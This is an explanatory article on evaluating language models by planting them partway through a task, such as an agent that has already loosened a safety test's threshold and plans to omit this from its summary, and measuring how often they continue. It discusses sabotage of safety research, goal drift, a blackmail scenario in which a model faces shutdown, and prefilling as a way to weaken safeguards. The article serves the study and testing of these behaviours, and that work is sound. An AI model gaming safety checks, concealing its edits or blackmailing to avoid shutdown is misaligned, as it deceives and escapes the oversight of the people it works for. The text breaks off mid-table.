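# Planting a language model partway through a task to study how it continues

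## How a model is placed partway through a task

In a typical test, a language model receives a question or task and does all the work that follows. Evaluators sometimes start it partway through instead. They write or select the first part of the work (some reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a record of actions), present it to the model as its own, and observe how it continues. A planted state is the point from which the model continues. This method lets evaluators study situations that a model seldom enters by itself, such as an attempt at sabotage that is already under way.

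A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. For example, one might be asked to clean up the tests that a company runs on each new AI model before release. One of those tests fails if the new model complies with more than 1% of a list of harmful requests. In the history that the agent receives, it opened that test a few steps ago, changed 1% to 5%, and wrote in its reasoning that nobody would check. The history ends with a test run in which everything passes, and the agent has to take the next step from there.

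Another model, not the agent, produced this history, and an evaluator cut it off at that line. The details are invented, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs tests of this design. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a separate model generates a realistic trajectory (the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool results) in which the agent sabotages a piece of research. The evaluators cut the trajectory at various points and give the tested model the part before the cut as its own task history. The setting is an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the tested model acts as a research assistant there, on jobs ranging from safety research to routine work like writing better tests. In some versions, the research would change or monitor the tested model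 itself.

### The transcript as the model's record

The substitution works because of the way a language model produces text. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer sequence. The sample output in DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the manual for a Chinese company's models, shows a short greeting arriving in ten pieces: "Hello", then "!", then an emoji, then "How", "can", "I" and so on. If c stands for everything in the context so far and y₁ … yₘ for a continuation, then

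P(y₁ … yₘ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | c, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

The formula has no term for who wrote c. If an experimenter replaces a sentence in c, every probability after it can change, but the calculation is the same as if the model had written the new sentence.

In a chat, the software divides the context into turns and labels each one as the user's or the model's, so a planted sentence goes after the model's label. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before an answer or an action. An agent also writes tool calls, which are short commands in a fixed format. The surrounding software executes each command, appends the result to the context as text, and runs the model again.

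Nothing inside the model changes between one of these runs and the next. Training fixed its weights beforehand, and they stay as they are for the whole session. What separates step 3 from step 30 is the text, so the developer's program has to send the text again each time. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* lists what goes back with every exchange: the standing instructions, the tools, the earlier messages and the encrypted record of the model's earlier reasoning. For the coding agent, then, the transcript is the only record of whether it weakened the test. It could look at the file, but the file would show a limit of 5% whoever had changed it. (Some models can recognise words that they did not write, which complicates matters.)

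### Four places to plant text

An experimenter who wants the agent to start from the weakened test can put the words in several places.

| Place | Planted text | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | "The refusal test fails at 3%. If I raise the limit to 5% it will pass, and the reviewers won't" | The rest of that sentence, then more reasoning |
| The start of an answer | "The clean-up is done and all safety tests pass. The only thing I changed was" | The rest of its report to the user |
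| A complete earlier turn | "I raised the limit on the refusal test to 5% so that the build passes." | A fresh reply, after the user asks for a summary |
| The agent's files or notes | A line in its notes file: "Refusal limit now 5%. Leave out of summary." | Its next step after opening the file |

Researchers call text planted in the model's own turn a prefill. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, built three kinds of prefill around harmless questions of taste. For instance, when a model consistently preferred indie games to blockbusters, they planted text arguing for blockbusters. The first kind placed this text in the model's reasoning and broke off mid-sentence. The second supplied roughly the first 25 words of the answer and also stopped mid-sentence. The third was a whole reply in an earlier turn, followed by a user message asking for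 one final choice.

Where the planted text is cut off affects how soon the model can change course. If it stops mid-sentence, the model has little freedom over its next few words because they have to complete the grammar, and it can reverse course only afterwards. After a finished turn, it can do so with its first token. The same model may therefore carry on less often after a finished turn than after a broken sentence, so figures from the two set-ups need a warning when presented side by side. Planting reasoning is also difficult because many closed models offer no way to write into the real reasoning channel. Wang and colleagues instead opened a visible block marked as thinking inside the answer, which they call an imperfect substitute because visible thinking tags are not the same as a hidden reasoning trace.

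An evaluator can also plant text in files or notes. The model receives this text as the result of a tool call, with no label marking it as the model's own output, and only the note itself indicates that an earlier session wrote it. The text is therefore weaker evidence of what the model did earlier than text in the model's own turns would be. Long tasks often run this way in practice, because a context has a maximum length and agents that exceed it work from summaries. Anthropic, for example, sells a feature that condenses older turns while keeping recent ones word for word. An evaluator can plant a state by changing one line of such a summary, without altering any of the model's turns.

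### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy gives the probability of each possible next action. A language model's policy is the probability it gives each possible next token. Text is on-policy if the tested model could plausibly have produced it at that point in the task, and off-policy if the model would be unlikely to produce it there. Examples of off-policy text include an evaluator's handwritten sentence or another model's work.

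Planted passages vary in how closely they resemble the model's own writing. An evaluator who runs the model on their own machine can measure this by checking how probable the model finds each token of the planted passage, compared with passages it wrote itself. A theatrical confession ("I shall now secretly ruin this project") would score badly. A dry remark about a flaky test, followed by a one-character edit, might score quite well even though the edit does the same damage.

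The cleanest way to get an on-policy starting point is to run the agent many times, wait for a run in which it weakens the test, and cut the transcript there. This is feasible for minor faults but mostly not for grave ones, and Wang and colleagues remark that on-policy examples of egregious misconduct are hard to elicit. The method's central difficulty is therefore that evaluators are most likely to need text the model didn't write for the states they most want to study, and no choice of insertion point solves this.

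### Resampling and scoring

Because the software picks tokens at random, one continuation is weak evidence of what the agent tends to do. The agent might restore the 1% limit on one attempt and leave it at 5% on the next. Evaluators therefore use resampling, which means generating many continuations, or rollouts, from the same point and counting how often each outcome occurs. If 5 rollouts in 100 continue the sabotage, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Resampling can also isolate the effect of one sentence, such as the remark that nobody would check. The experimenter samples 100 rollouts from just before the remark and 100 from just after it, then compares the counts.

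A rate measured over many rollouts from one planted state means something different from the same rate measured over one rollout from each of many states. If the model carries on in 5% of rollouts from a single state, its behaviour there varies. If it carries on in 5% of rollouts from a hundred different states, it could be that it always carries on from 5 of them and never from the other 95. Both designs are legitimate, but readers need to know which one produced the number.

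What evaluators count usually falls under four outcomes. In the case of the weakened test, the agent might:

- continue, for example by loosening a second test or by telling the user that no safety check was changed;
- ignore the matter, and get on with the clean-up with the limit still at 5%;
- correct it, and put the limit back to 1%;
- disclose it, and tell the user what happened.

An agent can correct a problem without disclosing it. If it quietly restores the limit, the code is repaired but its employer never learns what happened, which is a poor result if the point of the test is honesty. Another agent might report the edit and wait for instructions, leaving the code unrepaired. The border between continuing and ignoring is harder to draw. If the agent closes with "all tests pass", the statement is true but a reader will misunderstand it, and two careful graders could classify it differently.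 UK AISI asks whether the model surfaces and corrects the earlier problems or "actively continues" the sabotage. The word "actively" matters because a grader who counted mere silence as continuation would report higher rates from the same transcripts. The institute also compares the model's chain of thought with what it tells the user, to catch runs in which the model reasons about sabotage but gives an innocent-looking report.

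Another language model normally reads this output, and people check its verdicts because it can make mistakes. In UK AISI's companion test, where nothing was planted, the automatic grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, and human reviewers concluded that all of them were grader errors.

### Why evaluators start in the middle

Serious misconduct is too rare for evaluators to study by waiting for it to occur. If an agent sabotaged one session in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing even one example, while a company running millions of sessions would have hundreds of cases. UK AISI's unprompted tests of four Claude models found no sabotage, so they did not show how those models would behave once sabotage was under way. Planting a model partway through misconduct lets the evaluator sample as many continuations as their budget allows, but it does not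 measure how often the model would reach that point on its own.

Some starting points are also worth studying for their own sake, because agents take over work from one another. UK AISI gives the example of a research environment that uses several models, where one could take over a trajectory that another began and would ideally notice and fix the first model's mistakes. Such handovers are already routine. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* describes conversations in which a router switches models partway through, a substitute steps in after a refusal, or another provider's model takes a turn. In these conversations a model continues from a past it did not write, and a planted history reproduces that situation well, provided that the planted text resembles what the other model would have left behind.

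### Who can run these tests

Planting words at the start of a commercial model's answer used to be easy. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still promoted it for skipping preambles or forcing a format. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as it stood in early December 2026, tells developers to stop. From the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview onwards, a request that ends with a partly written model turn returns an error. Older models still accept such requests, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only older model the guide covers. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same restriction for that model.

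Anthropic suggests that developers who want to resume an interrupted answer quote it in a user message and ask the model to continue. For an evaluator, this changes the experiment, because the model now reads the words as something the user reports. Evaluators can still supply complete earlier turns. The ban on prefilled final turns does not apply to a trajectory that stops just after a tool result, because it ends with the tool's text and not the model's. This matters for agent tests like UK AISI's, whose four Claude models are all subject to the ban on the public interface.

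Reasoning is now the hardest place to insert text. On Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the interface checks that each encrypted block of reasoning comes back with exactly the instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped. The rule also applies to several slightly older models for accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced it to stop rivals from using the models' reasoning as training material, but it also affects evaluators. If an evaluator records a genuine session and then edits one early message, the model loses all the reasoning that came after the edit. Google checks signatures on the tool calls in the current turn. Google's *Thought signatures* strongly discourages developers from inserting calls that the model did not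 make, but it does allow them to transfer a trace from a different model.

Other providers are more permissive. DeepSeek has a trial option that lets users supply the opening words of a model's answer and also a chain of thought. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware can plant text anywhere in its context. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Prefilling can also be misused, because words placed in a model's turn can weaken its safeguards.

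As a result, independent work on planted reasoning and half-written answers tends to use open-weight models and older closed ones. With the strongest closed models, outsiders are mostly limited to planting earlier turns, files and notes. The companies don't have these limits with their own models, and they can share access. For example, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before release in a collaboration with Anthropic.

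## What a continuation rate can show in principle

Suppose that a model, placed just after the edit that weakened the safety test, goes on to sabotage more of the work in 7% of rollouts. A company that wants to deploy the model needs a different number, which is how often it will sabotage work in ordinary use. Basic probability connects the two:

P(outcome) = Σₛ P(reaching s) × P(outcome | s)

The sum is over the states s that a run can pass through, and every run must fall under exactly one of them. For the coding agent, s could be the transcript up to its first improper edit of a safety test, with one extra state for runs that contain no such edit. A planted-state experiment estimates P(outcome | s) only for the states the evaluator chose. It can't estimate P(reaching s), because the evaluator put the model in s.

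Leaving out P(reaching s) can reverse a ranking, as these invented figures show:

| | Reaches the state | Continues from it | Harmful runs per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 run in 10,000 | 7% | 7 |
| Model B | 1 run in 100 | 3% | 300 |

Model B does harm about 43 times as often as model A, although A scores worse on the planted test. A customer who compared only the continuation rates would pick the wrong model.

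Many different transcripts can end with a weakened test, though the table groups them into one planted state. Suppose an agent weakens the test in 100 runs, 95 times after mistaking the 1% limit for a typo and 5 times after remarking that nobody would check. If it goes on to further sabotage in 1% of rollouts after the mistake and 40% after the remark (invented numbers again), the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. An evaluator who planted only transcripts with the remark would report 40%.

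Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the same idea token by token. Let g(y) be the probability that a run with the opening y eventually ends in the event. g(y) is the average of g over every one-token extension of y, weighted by the model's probability for that token. Before the first token, g is the overall rate that the company wants to know. A planted-state experiment measures g at one opening. Nobody can compute g for every opening, because even GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and therefore about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

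A small probability can be estimated by splitting it into larger ones, and statisticians have a standard method for this called adaptive multilevel splitting. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains, the method sets a series of levels on the way to the rare event and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. Three steps with a 1% chance each give a probability of one in a million. A few thousand samples give a decent estimate of each step, whereas direct sampling would need many millions. A continuation rate could serve as the last step, but the multiplication is valid only if the planted states are a fair sample of the states the model reaches on its own.

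### Copies of a model's own past

A saved transcript of the model's own work meets part of that requirement. The probability of each continuation depends only on the text so far, not on who wrote it or when. If the agent really did weaken the test, resuming its transcript a month later is therefore statistically the same as letting the original run continue.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimation method built on this property. The software starts a few hundred or a few thousand responses to one prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At set checkpoints, it groups the unfinished responses by how close they seem to the rare event. It copies responses in the thinly populated groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total. For example,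 if a group's only response has a weight of 1/100 and the software turns it into four copies, each copy gets 1/400. The original model then continues all the copies. The estimated probability of the event is the combined weight of the final responses that show it. The researchers proved that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repeats, however the software groups the responses.

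One test of the new method measured how often a small story-writing model turned a harmless opening about a girl and a cabinet into a toxic story. Direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. One version of the method, with 14,336 samples per estimate, averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 repeats. This close agreement somewhat overstates how precise the figures are, because single repeats varied by more than the estimate itself and the direct figure is based on only about 13 toxic stories. For requests about illegal goods to Llama-3.1-8B, a more capable open-weight model, direct sampling gave a rate of 0.25% from 10,000 samples, and the method gave 0.31% from 1,024.

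The argument holds only for exact copies. They must have the same weights, so a later version of the model does not qualify. They must also use the same sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. The whole context must match too, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the markers between turns.

A planted state can be artificial because the evaluator chose off-policy text or an untypical example of the model's own text. A genuine transcript can also become artificial if its content or formatting changes when the evaluator loads it. Suppose the agent reasoned, "The policy page says 5%, so this 1% must be a typo", and the interface removes that reasoning. The model then continues from a record of an agent that loosened a safety test for no apparent reason. If the product routinely deletes old reasoning,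 however, the transcript without it is the faithful copy. Formatting changes, such as retyping a tool call as ordinary prose, have similar effects.

For agents, the environment also has to match the transcript. If the transcript shows the limit at 5% but the file on the evaluator's test machine still has 1%, the copy stops being exact as soon as the agent opens the file.

The same property lets researchers resample from any sentence of a model's reasoning, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do in *Thought Branches*. Resampling doesn't help if there is no genuine transcript of the behaviour to copy.

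### Weighting planted text by its probability

An evaluator without genuine transcripts can still try to estimate the overall rate from planted ones using importance sampling, which corrects for how unlikely the model was to write them.

Let y be an opening passage of fixed length, p(y) the probability that the model writes it, and r(y) the continuation rate from it. The decomposition above then becomes

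P(event) = Σ p(y) × r(y)

Now let the planted passages come from some other source, which produces y with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

P(event) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × r(y)

This is an average over the source's passages, in which each passage has the weight w(y) = p(y) / q(y). So the evaluator draws N passages from the source, lets the model continue each one once, records Eᵢ = 1 if the event follows and 0 if not, and computes

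estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) × Eᵢ

The estimate is unbiased provided that the source has some chance of producing every passage through which the model could reach the event.

A small invented case shows how this works and how it fails. Suppose that an agent can slide into sabotage in two ways. It writes a blatant plan once in 100,000 runs and continues from it half the time. It writes a quiet shortcut once in 1,000 runs and continues from that 10% of the time. The true rate is 0.00001 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000105, or 105 per million. An evaluator who doesn't know this plants passages in 1,000 rollouts:

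| Share of rollouts that start from the quiet shortcut | Estimated rate per million |
|---|---|
| Half | About 105 |
| None | About 5 |
| 1 in 1,000, on average | About 5 in nine experiments out of ten, and 1,000 or more in the tenth |

With an even split, about 250 blatant plans and 50 shortcuts lead to sabotage, a raw continuation rate of 30%. Weighting each plan by 0.00002 and each shortcut by 0.002 reduces this to the correct rate of 105 per million.

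If the evaluator never thinks of the shortcut, the estimate is 21 times too low. The data would not show the error, because about 500 of the 1,000 rollouts end in sabotage, which makes the estimate look precise.

If the source produces the shortcut only occasionally, each shortcut has a weight of 1, and a single continued shortcut counts 200 times as much as all the continued plans together. Most experiments contain no continued shortcut and give an estimate that is far too low, while a few contain one and give an estimate about ten times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, since it is right on average over many experiments, but an evaluator usually runs the experiment once.

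Yang and colleagues give the general formula. If μ is the true rate and ρ is the share of planted runs that end in the event, the variance of the estimate is

(μ² / N) × [(1 − ρ) / ρ + χ² / ρ]

where χ² measures how far the planted routes to the event differ, in their relative frequency, from the model's own routes. Planting more incriminating text raises ρ and shrinks the left-hand term, but it can enlarge χ² by more. Estimating χ² from the data is unreliable because the routes that contribute most to it are the ones least likely to turn up in a sample.

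The problem gets worse with length, because the weight of a passage is a product over its tokens. If the model gives each token a probability 20% lower than the source does, a 50-token passage has a weight of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. For a passage written by hand, q(y) is unknown, because nobody can tell how often its author would have written something else. The evaluator can still say that the overall rate is at least p(y) × r(y). But for 30 tokens that the model would each have written with probability 0.3, p(y) is about 2 in 10¹⁶, so this lower bound is too small to be useful.

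Early work such as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used importance sampling to search for unusual inputs. Yang and colleagues keep the input fixed and look for unusual outputs. They train a copy of the model until the event they are studying becomes common, penalizing the copy for departing from the original's probabilities, and then sample from the copy. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for the average event below 10⁻⁷. That is a good result for events this rare, but both models in the study were small and the researchers chose events whose true rates they could verify. When EleutherAI,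 an AI research group, weighted planted reasoning to estimate rates of cheating on coding tasks, its estimates were far too low while cheating was still rare.

### When no rollout continues

Planted-state tests often find no continuations. If the true continuation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

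So 100 rollouts without a continuation are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Model B in the first table, which continues in 3% of rollouts and does harm in 300 runs per million, would show no continuations in such a test about one time in twenty. An evaluator needs about 3,000 rollouts without a continuation to push the bound below one in 1,000. With very few trials, the shortcut overstates the bound. For n = 10, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

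The bound applies only to the state or set of states that the rollouts sampled. Ten rollouts from each of ten states are harder to interpret, because if the model does the same thing every time it starts from a given state, there were effectively only ten trials and the bound is 26%. A grader that catches only two thirds of the real cases also raises the bound, from 3/n to 4.5/n.

Combining planted and ordinary runs can give a much tighter bound than either alone. Suppose the agent never tampers with a safety test in 10,000 ordinary runs, and never continues in 100 rollouts planted just after such tampering. The ordinary runs limit the rate of tampering to 0.03%, and the planted ones limit the continuation rate to 3%. Multiplying these limits bounds the chance that the agent tampers and then continues at 9 in a million per run, with at least 90% confidence, since each limit has a 5% chance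 of being wrong. Ordinary runs alone would have to number in the hundreds of thousands to establish the same bound. This is probably the best statistical case for the method, but it covers only harm that passes through the kind of state that was planted, and it again assumes that the planted examples resemble the ones the agent would reach.

### Continuing, starting and having a goal

Describing a model that continues planted sabotage as "willing to sabotage" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model would continue sabotage already under way, that it would start sabotage itself, or that it has a stable goal which the sabotage serves, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

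*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models start to drift from a goal and whether they continue a drift already under way. Models managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages inside the simulation pressed for lower emissions. The older GPT-4o-mini yielded to this pressure. All the other models, which were current in 2025, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with hardly a lapse. The researchers then took a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had yielded and had the other models run the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly moved further from the profit goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. A test that measured only whether models start to drift would have rated these four about equally.

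Some of this inherited drift may be inertia. The score depends on how much of the fund is in the wrong stocks, so a model that takes over a bad portfolio and leaves it alone counts as drifting. In a related version of the experiment, most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks already in the portfolio. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the profit goal only when the instructions explicitly applied that goal to the whole budget, including current holdings.

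A model can also start misbehaving often but seldom continue. An agent that weakens a test once in 100 runs and nearly always restores it at the next step would have a low continuation rate from a planted state where the test is already weakened. Its developer would still want to know why it weakens tests.

Persistence in one transcript is poor evidence of a goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the standing instructions to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet switched when it could reason at length first. The 15 steps of profit-seeking in its context explain Qwen3-235B's behaviour well enough without a lasting attachment to profit. A model would give better evidence of a goal if it worked towards the same result from different starting points and by different means, and kept trying when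 a method failed.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. They object to measuring a propensity with a single rate because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. Instead, they rate each test question by how much of a tendency, such as risk aversion, a model can have and still answer well, and then estimate where the model lies on that scale. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, though the questions were easy multiple-choice ones about traits like risk-taking and colour preference. Nobody has a comparable scale for sabotage, so a continuation rate means little without a description of the situations in which it was measured.

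### Dispositions that a test can hide

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes for a thing to have a disposition, and their examples help interpret tests in which nothing happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. For example, a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes a conditional account of what models can do. If the simple analysis were right, planting would test a disposition directly. The evaluator would put the model in the state, and what it did there would show whether it had the disposition.

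A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, because the packing blocks the process that leads from the blow to the break. Most people would still call the glass fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. A planted-state test can easily contain such a mask. If an odd phrase in the planted text leads the model to reason that it is being tested, or if its next command needs an approval that never comes, the sabotage stops. The model still has the tendency to sabotage, and its next deployment may not include the obstacle.

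*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that toughens it the moment anything hits it. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if testing it removes it, as the spell removes the glass's fragility. A live wire behind a fast circuit breaker is a more ordinary example. A test can't remove a tendency from a language model's weights, because they stay fixed during a run. But the model's next step also depends on the context, which the planted text changes. If the disposition belongs to the weights alone, a phrase that gives the test away acts as a mask. If it belongs to the weights and context together, the phrase is closer to a fink. In either case, a failure to continue would not prove that the disposition was absent.

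A test can also mislead by detecting a disposition that the thing lacked before. Lewis points out that a thing may gain a disposition at the moment of testing, like a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live when something touches it. The models that took over GPT-4o-mini's drift might have done this, since they showed no sign of it until they received the history.

Lewis repaired the analysis by asking what a thing would do if it kept its relevant internal properties throughout the test. This handles the sorcerer, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't obviously handle masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still survives. The repair is therefore of limited use for language models, because their weights never change during a test. Other philosophers specify the circumstances more precisely. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break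 when struck without packing, but not when merely struck. Evaluators can do the same by reporting a rate with its conditions, such as "2% when nothing in the context suggests a test", but they then have to show that the condition held.

A proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman is closer to what evaluators do. They hold that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This also explains how one thing can be more disposed to do M than another. The standard objection is that nobody knows how to weight the possible cases. For a deployed model, a natural answer is to weight each state by how often the model reaches it in use. These weights are the P(reaching s) term in the decomposition, so the same model can be more disposed to sabotage when one company uses it than when another does.

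Philosophers still dispute whether a glass is fragile if it has the structure of a fragile glass but also a built-in mechanism that changes this structure whenever something strikes it. Sungho Choi argues that it isn't, because the protection is part of the glass, and several critics disagree. A similar question arises for models that stop, since training might give a model a reliable habit of noticing misconduct in its own history and stopping. If the habit works wherever the model meets such a history, there is a good case that the model is not disposed to continue. If it works only when the text looks planted, it would not stop the model in ordinary use, just as packing material does not protect a glass once it has been removed.

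## Experiments that edit a model's reasoning

An evaluator learns something from planting a thought in a model's reasoning only if the model uses its reasoning to decide what to do. A model could settle on an answer as soon as it reads the question and then write reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed.

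Their main model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight standard sets, with 100 samples of reasoning per question. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. In one question, for example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and picked 4.67%.

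To compare the sets, let m(f) be the share of cases in which the answer stays the same when the cut or mistake comes after a fraction f of the reasoning. The score is the area over that curve:

score = ∫₀¹ [1 − m(f)] df

The score is 0 if the answer never changes, and it rises as the model depends more on what it wrote. Algebra problems scored 0.44 when the reasoning was cut short and 0.52 when a mistake was added, while easy school science questions scored 0.02 and 0.07. The model rarely needed reasoning for the science questions, since it got 96% of them right without any, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

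If this carries over to agents, planted thoughts should matter most in tasks that a model can't do without thinking. A sabotage plan with several steps is probably such a task, but a simple choice to accept or decline a request may not be.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the edit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a sum in which someone with 5 apples buys 3 more. The researchers change the 3 to a 7 and the total from 8 to 12. The model may continue with 8 as if nothing had happened, point out the slip and correct it, or carry on with 12. The final answer is right whether the model ignores the change or corrects it, and Lanham and colleagues' score treats the two alike. (Other researchers have studied recovery from wrong mathematics in much more detail.)

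Long reasoning also contains redundant steps. When *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested edits to single steps, models could still recover the correct answer from the remaining steps. Redundancy was less of a problem in 2023, when the reasoning that Lanham and colleagues collected averaged four sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with a model whose responses to hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences.

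They also found a flaw in forcing the model to answer early. If the model needs a certain sentence to get the answer but always writes it late, stopping it anywhere before that sentence produces a wrong answer. All the earlier sentences then look useless, including the one that led the model to the right approach. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model noted that each of the five digits stands for four binary digits and headed for 20, though the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three. Once it had chosen this shortcut, multiplying 5 by 4 was routine, but a test that forces early answers can make the multiplication look like the only step that mattered.

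Their alternative is to resample, comparing 100 complete rollouts that keep a sentence Sᵢ with 100 in which the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. The importance of Sᵢ is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

A is the outcome when the sentence stays, and A′ is the outcome when the model replaces it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × ln[P(a)/Q(a)] over all outcomes a, and it is 0 when P and Q are identical. If an agent sabotages its task in 60% of rollouts with the sentence and 50% without it, the importance is about 0.02. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ excludes rollouts in which the model only rephrased the old sentence. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning,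 and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for the data.

Calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer early, but with resampling, the sentences that mattered most were those that stated a plan or expressed doubt about the previous step.

### Thoughts that return after removal

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues applied this method to blackmail. They adapted an earlier Anthropic scenario in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a consulting firm's email. Alex learns that the firm will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 pm, and that the executive in charge, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence of that reasoning.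 Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

By the formula above, all types of sentence came out about equally important, because a model that loses a thought at one point often has it again later. Suppose the coding agent's remark that nobody would check the safety test disappears from its reasoning. Ten sentences on, it may write that reviewers never open that file. The researchers therefore measured resilience, which is how often an idea comes back after removal:

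1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Search the new reasoning for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the match is close enough, add one to the score, move to the matching sentence and repeat from there.
4. If nothing matches, stop.

They then measured importance again, using only the rollouts in which the idea never came back:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

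Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and vanished after one to four rounds. Their importance was also negligible, at roughly 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, this is a shift of two to four percentage points, and chance alone often produces a bigger gap between two sets of 100 rollouts. Adding more self-preservation sentences hardly changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that made a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, scored higher.

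The high score for planning comes partly from how it is measured. A model that never again writes anything like a plan to threaten Kyle can hardly threaten him, so requiring that no such plan reappears selects rollouts without blackmail, whatever the cause. The same bias would have raised the score for self-preservation if talk of survival usually accompanied blackmail, so the near-zero score for self-preservation is more convincing than the high score for planning.

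The threat of being wiped may still influence the model, because the experiment removes only a stated motive. The emails announcing the wipe stay in the context in every rollout, and the standing instructions tell Alex to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive, since a model's internal workings may not match its text. Still, an evaluator who plants "my survival comes first" and then sees blackmail has little reason to think the sentence caused it.

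### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

The same researchers then tried to deter the models by inserting second thoughts, such as doubt, ethical concern or a pause, into their reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. They wrote some of the sentences themselves, took some from another model's reasoning, and took others from the same model's reasoning in a different run. Only the remaining sentences were on-policy. To get these, the researchers had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

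A grader compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shifts | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shifts |
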